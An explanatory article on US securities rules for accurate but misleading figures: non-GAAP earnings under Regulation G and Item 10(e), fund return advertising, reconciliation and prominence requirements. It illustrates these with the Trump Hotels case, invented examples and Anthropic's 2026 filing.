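# Regulating accurate but misleading numbers: non-GAAP metrics and advertised fund returns

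## How accurate earnings and return figures can mislead

Public companies in the United States report their profits every quarter, and investment funds advertise their past returns. A company or fund can calculate such a figure correctly and still mislead readers, for example into believing that a shrinking business is growing. The main US rules against this come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Regulation G and Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K govern companies, while Rule 482 and the Marketing Rule govern funds and investment advisers.

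The SEC has at most five commissioners, who adopt rules by vote and decide whether to bring or settle a case. Its staff of lawyers and accountants reads companies' filings, writes to companies whose figures concern them, investigates possible violations and publishes guidance on how it interprets the rules. This guidance is not itself binding, but a company that departs from it can expect a letter from the staff. *A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) traces three main rounds of staff guidance on adjusted earnings, in 2010, 2016 and 2022.

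### GAAP earnings and adjusted earnings

Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the standard rules for preparing a company's financial statements. They determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue and how a company spreads the cost of a building over the years it uses it. Net income under GAAP includes nearly all of a period's income and expenses, whether or not they will recur. A manufacturer that shuts a factory deducts the cost of the closure from that quarter's earnings, and a reader who wants to know what the remaining factories earn has to add that cost back.

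Companies often do the adding back themselves, and the SEC calls the result a non-GAAP financial measure. *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, the release that introduced Regulation G, defines this as a numerical measure of past or future performance, financial position or cash flows that leaves out amounts the nearest GAAP figure includes, or includes amounts it leaves out. Operating income without "non-recurring" costs is one example. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) is another, even if every component comes from the GAAP accounts. The definition doesn't cover counts of employees or subscribers, or sales per square foot if the sales figure follows GAAP. Around 2000, most people called adjusted earnings "pro forma", a term that had no defined meaning in this setting, as the SEC pointed out in the Federal Register (2001).

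The practice was already common in 2001, when some 1,500 companies put pro forma figures in their press releases, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Feds proposing new rules on pro forma reporting*. Ashby and colleagues find that in the decade to 2023, adjusted earnings per share were available for 52% to 60% of companies in a given quarter, either from managers or from the analysts who follow the company. In a random sample of earnings announcements from that decade, the costs that companies most often removed were the amortization of intangible assets (the gradual write-off of things like acquired patents and customer lists), restructuring charges and pay in stock.

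### The Trump Hotels case

Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, which Donald Trump chaired, owned the Trump Taj Mahal in Atlantic City and other casinos. On 25 October 1999 it announced third-quarter net income of $14.0 million, or $0.63 a share, before a one-time charge. It had earned $5.3 million, or $0.24 a share, a year earlier, and analysts' forecasts compiled by the data service First Call stood at $0.54 a share. The charge, for closing the Trump World's Fair casino, was $81.4 million. Under GAAP, which counted the charge, the company had lost $67.4 million, or $3.04 a share. That loss appeared in the financial data attached to the press release, so the company did not hide the charge.

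It did keep quiet about a gain. The facts are in the SEC's *In the Matter of Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, Inc* (2002), the order that settled the case. In September 1999 an All Star Café restaurant gave up its lease at the Taj Mahal and left its fittings and other property behind. On its auditor's advice, and in conformity with GAAP, the company recorded their estimated value of $17.2 million as operating income. The company took the charge out of its adjusted figure and left this income in. The SEC worked out what the quarter looked like without it:

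| | Third quarter 1998 | Third quarter 1999, as announced | Third quarter 1999, without the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $397.4 million | $403.1 million | $385.9 million |
| Net income before the charge | $5.3 million | $14.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Earnings per share | $0.24 | $0.63 | $0.14 |

(Removing the gain lowers net income by only $10.9 million. The SEC did not explain the difference in its order.)

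Readers had little chance of spotting the gain from the café. In earlier releases the company had split its revenue into casino, rooms, food and beverage, and "other", and the gain would have shown up under "other". For this quarter the chief executive ordered a "streamlined" format, similar to one some competitors used, with a single revenue line for each casino. The GAAP loss didn't reveal the gain either, because it included both the gain and the charge.

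The chief executive credited the results to higher operating margins, lower marketing costs and better sales outside the casino business. The SEC called these statements "nominally true", but without the gain, margins had risen by 0.4%. On a call with analysts that morning, he cited the Taj Mahal's revenues as proof that the push for non-casino sales had worked. Without the gain, those sales had risen by $300,000, less than 1%.

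The shares rose 7.8% that day, from $4 to $4.3125, on about five times the previous day's volume. Analysts soon began asking where the extra revenue had come from, and within hours the finance chief was telling callers about the café. Even so, some professionals were misled. Analysts at Deutsche Banc Alex Brown raised their forecast for the year on 26 October, then reported on 28 October that roughly $0.47 of the $0.63 was an accounting gain. A local newspaper ran the story the same day, and the shares fell about 6%. Two daily moves in a $4 stock are weak evidence of what investors believed, but they are consistent with investors having been misled at first.

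On 16 January 2002 the SEC (2002) announced the settlement as its first case over pro forma reporting. The SEC reasoned that Trump Hotels, by naming one one-time item it had excluded, led readers to think that no other significant one-time item remained in the figure. The comparison with forecasts made this worse, because analysts forecast earnings from continuing operations. The SEC found that the company had broken the antifraud law knowingly or recklessly, and ordered it to commit no further violations. The order imposed no fine, and the company neither admitted nor denied the findings. In its own statement, Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts described the fault as a failure to "break out" a non-recurring item, which it said it had promptly corrected. Jay Goldberg, speaking for Donald Trump in CNN/Money's *SEC cites Trump Hotels* (2002), blamed a single act by an executive who had since left.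 *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) puts the abnormal fall in the shares (the fall beyond what would otherwise be expected) on the day of the SEC's action at roughly 10%.

### A fund's return, and an invented advertisement

A mutual fund pools investors' money and buys securities with it. Its net asset value, the worth of one share, is the fund's assets minus its liabilities, divided by the number of shares. The SEC's *Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)* (2016) lists three ways investors gain: dividends that the fund passes on, distributions of profit on securities it has sold, and a rise in the net asset value. Total return is the sum of the three as a percentage of the starting value. A share that begins the year at $20, pays out $0.60 and ends at $21 has a total return of 8%. Over longer periods, the calculation normally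 assumes that investors reinvest the payouts in the fund.

Funds pay their running costs out of their own assets, so a return calculated from net asset value is already net of those costs. Calculating a gross return, before fees, means adding them back. The difference between gross and net returns grows with time. In an SEC illustration, $10,000 earning 5% a year before expenses becomes $19,612 after 20 years if expenses are 1.5% a year, and $24,002 if they are 0.5%.

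Now suppose that Northgate, an invented fund manager, runs four funds and advertises one of them: "Northgate Growth's portfolio has returned 17.5% a year over the past three years. What did your savings account pay?" Over the past five years the portfolio returned 3%, −24%, 26%, 15% and 12% before fees. The last three years do compound to 17.5% a year, so the advertised figure is accurate. But Northgate charges 1.5% of assets a year, which left investors with 15.8%. Someone who held the fund for all five years earned 3.3% a year after fees. Most of the gap between 17.5% and 3.3% comes from the choice of period rather than the fee. If the broad stock market returned 19% a year over the same three years, the fund also did worse than the market, and comparing it with a savings account made it look better.

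The SEC had similar concerns about real advertisements. In *Amendments to Investment Company Advertising Rules* (2003), it traced its concerns to 1999 and 2000, when many funds had extraordinary results and built campaigns around them. By 2003, as markets recovered, commentators were again complaining about funds that advertised flattering short-term returns.

### What a presenter can choose

Trump Hotels and Northgate both did their arithmetic correctly, but each used presenter discretion, the freedom to make several separate choices about how to report a figure.

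An accurate figure can mislead through the choice of what to leave out, what to compare it with, and which period it covers. Trump Hotels left out a charge but kept a gain, and it merged its revenue lines, which removed the detail that would have revealed the gain. Northgate left out its fees. Trump Hotels compared its earnings with a forecast of $0.54 that analysts had calculated on a different basis, and Northgate compared its return with a savings account instead of the stock market. The choice of period matters most for funds. Northgate could start its three years right after a crash, whereas a company reporting a quarter can't choose its dates.

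A presenter also chooses which cases to show and which figures to emphasize. Northgate advertised one fund of four, and the chief executive of Trump Hotels directed analysts to the Taj Mahal, the casino where the gain arose. The press release put the $0.63 in its text and the $3.04 loss in its tables. Kolev and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Bowen and others, which found that companies tended to emphasize whichever measure, GAAP or adjusted, made them look better.

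Checking the records can expose a false figure, but not an accurate one that misleads. If Trump Hotels had booked revenue from guests who never came, an auditor could have caught it this way. The same check would have found the $17.2 million from the café deal correctly recorded, and recalculating Northgate's return gives 17.5% again. Finding the fault in either case requires asking what a reader would conclude from the figure and whether that conclusion is true. The SEC had made this point about adjusted earnings in the Federal Register six weeks before the Trump Hotels order, saying that literally true statements about results may mislead if they omit material information, and that the law's ban on half-truths covers them. The distinction between false and misleading is not always clear. A company that labels a cost "non-recurring" after paying the same cost every year for a decade has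 arguably made a false statement, even if the amount is exact.

### The case for adjusted figures

Leaving out the World's Fair charge was defensible on its own, because the closure was a one-time event and a quarterly loss of $67.4 million is a poor guide to what the remaining casinos will earn. Trump Hotels went wrong by adjusting in only one direction. In the Federal Register notice that warned companies, the SEC also wrote that pro forma information "can serve useful purposes", such as a meaningful comparison with earlier periods or a focus on core operations.

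Researchers have found a good deal of support for this. Kolev and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which adjusted earnings were on average more "value-relevant" than GAAP earnings, which roughly means that they were more closely related to share prices. Ashby and colleagues test prediction directly by estimating how strongly a company's adjusted earnings for one quarter, and the amounts it excluded, are each associated with operating performance over the next four quarters. For 2013 to 2023, the coefficients were 2.838 on adjusted earnings and 0.638 on exclusions when they measured performance by operating earnings, and 2.556 and 0.272 when they used operating cash flow. Adjusted earnings were therefore 4.4 to 9.4 times as persistent as the exclusions, so on the whole companies do leave out the parts of their earnings that matter less for future performance.

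Companies do not exclude only one-off or non-cash items. If they did, the coefficients on the excluded items should be close to zero, and 0.638 is well above that. Kolev and colleagues also cite work showing that managers used adjusted earnings to reach targets. And an average over thousands of companies may not hold for any one of them, as Trump Hotels shareholders found.

An older objection is that adjusted earnings are hard to compare across companies. In its 2002 proposal for Regulation G, the SEC repeated its earlier warning that if GAAP income describes an industry badly, the answer is not for each company to pick its own measure and present it "to its shareholders as Truth". The objection still has force. In their hand-read sample for the recent decade, Ashby and colleagues found that 38.5% of the announcements excluded at least one item too unusual to have its own category, so two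 companies' adjusted earnings may not be comparable. US policy has been to let companies keep publishing these figures but require them to reconcile each one to the nearest GAAP figure.

### Whom the rules cover

Congress told the SEC to write that policy into rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of accounting scandals. Regulation G took effect on 28 March 2003. Under the SEC's release, it applies to companies that must file regular reports with the agency, and to anyone acting for them, whenever they publicly disclose material information that includes a non-GAAP measure, whether in a press release or a remark on a webcast. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K sets further conditions for documents filed with the SEC, such as annual reports. Foreign companies have a limited exception from Regulation G for figures they publish abroad.

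Neither Regulation G nor Item 10(e) applies to registered investment companies, the legal category that includes mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. The Securities Act of 1933 governs their advertisements. It restricts the promotion of securities on offer because Congress wanted investors to decide on the basis of a full prospectus. Mutual funds sell new shares continuously, so without an exception the restriction would always apply to them. Rule 482 lets funds advertise their performance on set conditions, and the SEC (2025) describes it as the most important of its advertising rules for funds. The Marketing Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2020 under the Investment Advisers Act, covers registered advisers when they promote their services or the private funds they run.

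One firm can therefore fall under several of these rules at once. A listed asset manager reports its own profits under Regulation G, advertises its mutual funds under Rule 482 and pitches to pension plans under the Marketing Rule. Business development companies are closed-end funds that invest mainly in smaller businesses. They need not register as investment companies, so they are not exempt from Regulation G, and Rule 482 also covers their advertisements.

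## Reconciling an adjusted figure to the standard one

Under Regulation G, a company that publishes a non-GAAP measure must also publish the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation showing the differences between the two. The SEC's *PART 244 — REGULATION G* (2003) allows the reconciliation to be presented by a schedule "or other clearly understandable method", but it must be in numbers for past periods. A company also breaks the regulation if the measure, together with any accompanying information, misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep the presentation from being misleading.

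### A worked example

Larkfield Instruments, an invented maker of laboratory equipment with 40 million shares, lost $12.0 million last quarter under GAAP. It wants to announce an adjusted profit of $4.0 million, so it publishes this table:

| | $ million | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | −12.0 | −$0.30 |
| Add back: amortization of acquired intangible assets | +8.0 | +$0.20 |
| Add back: pay in stock | +10.0 | +$0.25 |
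| Add back: restructuring charges | +6.0 | +$0.15 |
| Remove: gain on sale of a warehouse | −4.0 | −$0.10 |
| Income tax on the adjustments | −4.0 | −$0.10 |
| Adjusted net income | 4.0 | $0.10 |

A reader can trace the first line of the reconciliation to the income statement. The amortization used no cash this quarter, but Larkfield did pay for the acquisitions that brought in the intangible assets. If it grows mainly by buying other companies, ignoring the amortization leaves out much of the cost of that growth. The stock pay also used no cash, but a reader can check whether it is rising faster than revenue and whether the share count is growing too.

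The restructuring line is most useful when compared with the same line in earlier reconciliations. If Larkfield has added back a similar amount in six of the past eight quarters, restructuring is an ordinary cost of its business. This comparison works only if Larkfield calculates its adjusted profit the same way each time. The SEC warned in 2003 that changing the method without fully describing the change could break the rule. The warehouse line shows that Larkfield excluded a one-time gain as well as its charges.

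Tax has its own line because of the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff interpretations last updated in December 2022. The staff object to companies showing each adjustment "net of tax", which would hide the rate. Larkfield's $4.0 million of tax is 20% of its $20.0 million of net adjustments, and a reader can compare that with the rate the company normally pays. If Larkfield had left the tax out, its adjusted profit would have doubled to $8.0 million. The staff also expect a company that publishes adjusted earnings per share to reconcile them to GAAP earnings per share, which is why the table has its last column.

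An itemized reconciliation lets readers reverse an adjustment they disagree with, which they couldn't do with only the two totals. Someone who thinks stock pay should count as a cost like any other pay would deduct the $10.0 million, reverse the related $2.0 million tax adjustment, and arrive at a loss of $4.0 million.

The SEC expected reconciliations to cost companies very little. It assumed that each of some 14,000 public companies would prepare about six a year, and that each reconciliation would take a junior accountant half an hour at $26 an hour, for a total of $1,092,000 a year. Most of the companies that answered its questions were already preparing reconciliations, for internal use or for publication. The SEC also expected investors to price shares more accurately, but neither it nor anyone who commented on the proposal quantified this benefit.

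### Which GAAP figure is comparable

The SEC chose not to define "most directly comparable" so that companies could judge for themselves which GAAP measure qualifies. Its staff's general view was that a performance measure should be presented alongside net income or income from continuing operations, and a measure of cash generated alongside figures from the cash flow statement. The staff are stricter about EBITDA. A company that uses it as a performance measure must reconcile it to net income, not operating income, because EBITDA adjusts for items that operating income doesn't include.

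The choice of starting figure can greatly change the apparent size of the adjustments. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) compares a GAAP net loss of $80 billion for the first half of that year with adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. Nearly all of that loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of only $693 million for the same six months. A reconciliation that starts from the operating loss requires about $2.3 billion of adjustments, compared with about $82 billion from the net loss. Operating loss is the closer match for adjusted operating income, but a reader who sees only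 that reconciliation won't see the company's largest charge.

In its next quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and adjusted operating income of $2.463 billion, a difference of $3.03 billion. Rijo reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Readers can infer from the totals that the company didn't add back all of the $5.0 billion, unless it also removed some very large gains. But they would need a line-by-line table to tell whether it added back the donation charges.

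### What a reconciliation cannot show

If Regulation G had been in force in 1999, Trump Hotels would have had to reconcile its adjusted income to its GAAP loss. The table would have needed only one line, the $81.4 million charge for the casino closure, and it would have added up exactly. The café gain would not have appeared, because the company counted it in both figures. A reconciliation lists only the items a presenter took out, so it doesn't show items that the presenter should have taken out but didn't.

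Analysts would therefore have had only the information already in the press release, in a tidier form. The SEC would have had to use the regulation's other half, the ban on misleading presentations, to address the gain, and someone would have had to discover the gain first.

### The edges of the definition

A company does not have to reconcile a figure that leaves out and adds nothing compared with the nearest GAAP figure, however selectively it uses that figure. The chief executive of Trump Hotels cited Taj Mahal revenue to analysts that included the café gain, but the company had recorded the gain under GAAP, so the revenue figure would not have met the definition of a non-GAAP measure.

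A ratio calculated entirely from GAAP figures, such as operating margin (operating income divided by revenue), is not a non-GAAP measure. If a company adjusts either figure, it must reconcile the adjusted figure to GAAP and also show the ratio calculated from the GAAP figures. Revenue broken down by product is also not a non-GAAP measure unless the company adjusts the amounts.

For some figures the purpose or place of publication decides the matter:

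- GAAP requires public companies to report a profit for each segment of their business, so those profits are exempt. A company may add them up in the footnote that ties them to its accounts. If it quotes the same total anywhere else, the SEC staff treat it as a non-GAAP measure, because the total has no authoritative meaning outside that footnote.
- A bank's capital ratio is exempt if its regulator requires the bank to disclose it. A figure that merely follows a regulator's published guidance, without any requirement to disclose it, is not exempt.
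- Many multinationals restate their sales as if exchange rates had not moved. This "constant currency" figure is a non-GAAP measure, but a company can reconcile it by giving both amounts and describing the calculation.

Regulation G also exempts certain communications about mergers. The SEC originally proposed to cover forecasts for the combined business but dropped this after several commenters objected.

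### Three levels of duty

Suppose Larkfield's finance chief mentions the $4.0 million adjusted profit in a speech, and the company includes it in its earnings press release and again in its quarterly report. The company has different duties each time it presents the figure.

The speech is subject only to Regulation G. The press release is subject to more requirements, because a company that announces results for a finished quarter or year must also send the announcement to the SEC on Form 8-K, the form for reporting events between regular reports. The company "furnishes" the release, which is legally different from "filing" it. The quarterly report is filed, so all of Item 10(e) applies to it.

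| Requirement | Any public disclosure | Earnings release furnished on Form 8-K | Document filed with the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable GAAP figure and reconciliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presentation must not mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GAAP figure at least as prominent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of why the measure is useful to investors, and of any other material use management makes of it | No | Yes | Yes |
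| Item 10(e)'s specific prohibitions | No | No | Yes |

Those prohibitions cover certain adjustments, titles that readers could confuse with GAAP titles, and placing non-GAAP figures in the financial statements or their notes. The required statement of usefulness should be specific to the company and its measure, and the SEC wrote that it should not be boilerplate. A company may make the statement once in its annual report and then only has to keep it up to date.

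The middle level is a compromise. The SEC first proposed that companies file their earnings releases, which would have made the releases subject to every prohibition and to liability under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers misleading statements in filed documents. Commenters said companies might then disclose less or stop issuing releases. As a result, the release in which investors first see a quarter's earnings is subject to looser rules than the report that follows it. If a company chooses to file its release, all of Item 10(e) applies, according to Deloitte's *Appendix D — Summary of Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions*. Deloitte advises companies that only furnish their releases to consider the prohibitions anyway.

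Item 10(e) covers filed documents, including prospectuses, so it applied to Anthropic's adjusted operating income from the day the company filed. Regulation G, by contrast, applies to a company only once it has registered a class of shares or has to file regular reports.

IFRS 18, an international accounting standard that takes effect in January 2027, moves some of the measures that managers define into the notes to the financial statements, where auditors examine them. In the United States, Item 10(e) does nearly the opposite by keeping non-GAAP figures out of those notes. The American approach keeps the standard accounts clearly separate from the company's own version of them, but it also means that the auditor's opinion doesn't cover the adjusted figure or its reconciliation.

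### Spoken figures

A reconciliation table is hard to follow when read aloud on a conference call. Regulation G lets a speaker give only the adjusted figure if the GAAP figure and the reconciliation are on the company's website at the time and the speaker tells the audience where to find them. The SEC suggested keeping them there for at least 12 months.

Executives often give numbers on earnings calls that weren't in the press release. The company doesn't have to send these to the SEC on another Form 8-K if the call takes place within 48 hours after it furnished the release, the public can listen in, a widely distributed press release announced the call, and the new figures are on the company's website. The SEC staff accept a recording of the call as a way to post the figures, as long as investors can replay it and it includes all of them. If an executive unexpectedly discloses a number in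 answer to a question, the company has to post it promptly afterwards.

The exemption depends on the order of events. In one of the staff's examples, a company issues its release after the market closes and holds its call two hours later, before furnishing the release. It loses the exemption and must furnish a transcript or slides containing whatever was new on the call. The rules thoroughly cover making the material available, but an analyst who hears "adjusted profit of $4 million" on the call and doesn't visit the website still leaves with only that number.

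### Forecasts

When companies forecast adjusted earnings, they must reconcile the forecast to GAAP in numbers only "to the extent available without unreasonable efforts". Three of a sample of commenters contacted by the SEC said that they forecast adjusted earnings without having a GAAP forecast. They said they could describe the kinds of gains and charges that would separate the two, but could not put an amount on all of them, and might stop giving the forecasts if the SEC required amounts. The SEC had planned to require amounts in filed documents, but it relaxed that requirement too.

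A company that relies on the exception must still reconcile the items it can forecast. Say Larkfield forecasts an adjusted profit of $20 million for next year. It knows from its schedule that amortization will be $32 million, so it has to give that figure. It can't predict its restructuring charges, so it must disclose that a GAAP forecast is unavailable, identify the missing item and describe its "probable significance". Under the SEC staff's 2022 guidance, a company that omits this explanation, or places it less prominently than the forecast, has given the adjusted figure undue prominence.

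This is probably the weakest part of the duty. The items hardest to predict are often the large, irregular ones that separate an adjusted profit from a GAAP loss, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the company expects a GAAP profit. The company also knows far better than any outsider how much effort an estimate would take. The actual results, published a year later with a full reconciliation, partly remedy this by showing how large the missing items were.

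### Run-rate revenue

Regulation G does not cover operating statistics such as subscriber counts, which have no GAAP counterpart to reconcile to. In 2020 the SEC issued separate guidance on these key performance indicators, calling on companies to define each metric clearly and explain how they calculate it. The general law against misleading investors also applies.

Run-rate revenue, which scales a company's recent sales up to a year, is hard to classify as either an operating statistic or a measure of financial performance. Anthropic announced such figures while it was still private and outside Regulation G. Willison (2026) collected several of them on his blog: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion by early April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. He assumed at first that the company multiplied its latest month's sales by 12. In a second post two days later, Willison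 (2026) quoted a more exact formula that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had obtained from an unnamed source.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made the formula official in October. Run-rate revenue is 28 days of usage fees multiplied by 13, plus a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of the filing in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026). Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, nearly a year. An extra $100 million in usage fees during the 28 days adds $1.3 billion to run-rate revenue.

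An amendment in November put Anthropic's revenue run rate at about $81 billion as of 31 October. GAAP revenue for the quarter to 30 September was $16.956 billion, which is $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, the company also cautioned in the filing that the run rate was not a substitute for GAAP revenue or a forecast, that it had not been independently verified, that holidays could affect it, and that it could include fees from customers later found to be breaking the company's usage policies.

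It is debatable whether Regulation G's definition covers a figure like this. The SEC excluded statistics calculated entirely from GAAP figures, so a quarter's GAAP revenue multiplied by four would fall outside the definition. Anthropic's formula starts from fees over 28 days, a period for which the company publishes no GAAP revenue. If some of those fees would not count as revenue under GAAP, the result looks more like an adjusted figure. But most of the difference between $81 billion and the reported revenue comes from multiplication and timing, which a list of excluded costs would not explain.

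A rough reconciliation of the two figures is still possible. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September, so about $10 billion of the $13 billion gap is growth during October, after the quarter ended. The other $3 billion or so reflects growth within the quarter and any difference between fees and GAAP revenue. A company could publish a reconciliation like this in three lines, and it would tell investors more than a warning that the two figures differ.

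A run rate can turn out to be too low. The $30 billion run rate Anthropic announced in early April 2026 might have looked inflated, because its first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year. For a company growing that fast, the run rate was a better guide to the following quarter than the latest GAAP revenue was. If usage fell, the run rate would overstate revenue, because the formula would still project the last good month over a whole year. Anthropic warned in its own filing that growth in the run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

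## Giving the standard figure equal or greater prominence

Regulation G requires a company to publish the GAAP figure and a reconciliation, but not in any particular place. Larkfield could announce its $4.0 million adjusted profit in a headline, print the $12.0 million loss in a table nine pages later, and still comply. A reader who stopped at the headline would think the company made money.

Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K requires a company that reports a non-GAAP measure to present the comparable GAAP measure "with equal or greater prominence". An instruction to Form 8-K extends this requirement to earnings releases.

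The SEC said very little about what the phrase meant. According to Parrino's *Bringing order to non-GAAP financial measures*, the prominence proposal seems to have provoked no debate in 2002, and the SEC adopted it unchanged. For the next 13 years, companies learned the staff's views mainly from letters about individual releases. Many decided that a GAAP figure was prominent enough if it came straight after the adjusted one. The trade magazine *CFO* noticed that the software company Intuit had even moved its pro forma earnings higher up in its releases since Regulation G took effect. In May 2016, the staff published a list of presentations they considered non-compliant.

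### The staff's list

The current version, which the SEC staff last revised in December 2022, covers these choices:

| Choice | What the staff treat as undue prominence |
|---|---|
| Order | Putting the non-GAAP figure before the GAAP figure |
| Headlines and captions | Giving the non-GAAP figure and omitting the GAAP figure |
| Typeface | Setting the non-GAAP figure in bold or larger type |
| Adjectives | Calling the non-GAAP figure "record" or "exceptional" without describing the GAAP figure as prominently |
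| Charts and tables | Charting the non-GAAP figure without an equally prominent chart of the GAAP figure |
| Ratios | Giving a ratio based on an adjusted figure without an equally prominent GAAP ratio |
| Discussion | Analyzing the non-GAAP figure without a similar, equally prominent analysis of the GAAP figure |
| Reconciliation | Starting from the non-GAAP figure and working back to GAAP |

The staff interprets the rule more strictly than its wording when it comes to the order of the figures. Two figures cannot both come first, so they cannot be equally prominent in order, and the GAAP figure has to come first.

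Larkfield could start the reconciliation at its $4.0 million profit and subtract down to the $12.0 million loss. The arithmetic would be the same, but the table would then present the profit as the real result and the loss as what remains after some deductions. This item was not on the 2016 list; the staff first raised it in letters to companies and added it later.

The staff judge anything not on the list by its facts and circumstances. Parrino points out a tension between this approach and the list, which rules out individual phrases wherever they appear, so a release that gives a fair picture as a whole can still break the prominence rule because of its headline.

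### Rewriting an opening

Suppose Larkfield had revenue of $80.0 million last quarter. A year earlier it had a GAAP net loss of $8.0 million and adjusted net income of $3.2 million. Its draft press release begins:

> **Larkfield posts record adjusted net income, up 25%**
>
> Larkfield Instruments today announced adjusted net income of $4.0 million, or $0.10 a share, for the third quarter, as demand for its laboratory equipment remained strong. Adjusted net margin was 5.0%.

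Every number is right, but the opening breaks the staff's guidance in several places. It omits the net loss altogether, attaches "record" to the adjusted figure only, explains only that figure, and gives an adjusted margin with no GAAP margin. A compliant version might read:

> **Larkfield reports net loss of $12.0 million, up 50%, and adjusted net income of $4.0 million, up 25%**
>
> Larkfield Instruments today reported a net loss of $12.0 million, or $0.30 a share, for the third quarter, compared with a loss of $8.0 million, or $0.20 a share, a year earlier. Stock-based pay and restructuring charges each rose by $5.0 million, and a $4.0 million gain on the sale of a warehouse partly offset these increases. Adjusted net income was $4.0 million, or $0.10 a share, compared with $3.2 million, or $0.08 a share, as demand remained strong. Net margin was −15.0% and adjusted net margin was 5.0%.

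Larkfield could keep the word "record" if it described the loss just as prominently, perhaps as its largest in three years, though most companies would presumably rather drop the word.

### Which figure companies emphasize

Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto measured emphasis by hand in *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases*, a 2004 working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They read 1,518 releases from 253 companies, covering three quarters of 2001 and the same quarters of 2002. Each earnings figure scored 5 if it was in the headline, 4 if it first appeared in the opening two paragraphs, 3 if further down, 2 if only in the financial statements and 1 if absent. All the companies had published a pro forma figure in early 2001, so the sample provides little evidence about companies that avoided such figures.

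Pro forma earnings appeared in the headline of 20% of the releases, and GAAP earnings in the headline of 9%. GAAP earnings appeared only in the financial statements at the back of 17% of the releases, compared with 2% for pro forma earnings.

Companies emphasized a figure more when it had improved on the year before. Those with a pro forma profit and a GAAP loss, about a fifth of the sample, favored the profit. Because managers may simply stress whichever figure best describes their business, Bowen and colleagues also looked at changes within the same company. They found that emphasis shifted from quarter to quarter toward whichever figure looked better, and the most informative measure of a business is unlikely to change that often. The shifts were modest, at 2 to 8 percentiles in the main analysis.

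Share prices also responded almost twice as strongly to unexpected pro forma earnings when the figure was in the headline or the first two paragraphs as when it was lower down (coefficients of 0.30 and 0.17). The same comparison for GAAP earnings was not statistically significant. Investors may have had good reason to care about the figures that companies emphasized, so the stronger reaction doesn't prove that anyone was misled. Better evidence on that point comes from a 2004 experiment by Elliott, which Bowen and colleagues cite. Non-professional investors in the experiment judged a company's past performance more favorably when pro forma earnings came before GAAP earnings.

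Chen, Gee and Neilson (2021), in *Disclosure Prominence and the Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings*, find that a large proportion of companies that reported non-GAAP earnings per share between 2003 and 2016 put that figure ahead of the GAAP one, against the SEC's rule. On average, these companies' non-GAAP reporting was of higher quality than that of companies that complied. The same pattern held where no rule governed prominence, and investors ignored prominence when the quality was low. A minority of companies did use prominence to mislead, and their investors tended to monitor them less closely.

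If that is right, the rule suppresses a signal that companies usually give honestly. But the rule is meant for companies that mislead, and those companies had the least watchful investors, who have the most to gain from a prominent GAAP figure. The finding that investors ignore unjustified prominence is also less reassuring about small shareholders than about the market as a whole, because professionals can set a sensible price while individuals misread the headline.

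### The adjusted income statement

Larkfield's reconciliation adds back $10.0 million of stock pay in a single line. It doesn't show which of the company's costs included that pay. A fuller disclosure would adjust the whole income statement:

| $ million | GAAP | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Cost of sales | −46.0 | −38.0 |
| Gross profit | 34.0 | 42.0 |
| Research | −18.0 | −14.0 |
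| Selling and administration | −29.0 | −23.0 |
| Restructuring | −6.0 | – |
| Gain on sale of warehouse | 4.0 | – |
| Operating result | −15.0 | 5.0 |
| Income tax | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Net result | −12.0 | 4.0 |

Together with the reconciliation, this table shows that $4.0 million of the stock pay went to research staff and $6.0 million to selling and administration, and that all the amortization was in cost of sales. An analyst needs this breakdown to forecast Larkfield's adjusted profit line by line.

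The SEC staff still object to a non-GAAP income statement, even as part of the required reconciliation, because they think it gives the adjusted figures undue prominence. They define it as a statement that consists of non-GAAP measures and has all or most of the lines and subtotals of a GAAP income statement. They don't explain their view, but the SEC's 2002 proposal referred to giving a non-GAAP measure "greater authority or prominence". "Authority" is probably the better word here, because a full column of adjusted figures looks like a second set of accounts. Larkfield could still reconcile one or two lines, such as gross profit, because the definition covers only statements with "all or most" of the lines.

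Gomez, Heflin and Wang (2023), in *Securities and Exchange Commission Regulation and Non-GAAP Income Statements*, studied companies that stopped publishing non-GAAP income statements because the SEC had told them to in a comment letter. They compared the change at these companies with the change at others over the same period (a difference-in-differences design), to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. After the companies dropped the statements, their non-GAAP earnings and their earnings announcements as a whole became less informative. The gap between better- and worse-informed investors widened, and analysts' forecasts became less accurate and further apart. When one company received a letter about its non-GAAP income statement, others in its industry also became more likely to drop theirs.

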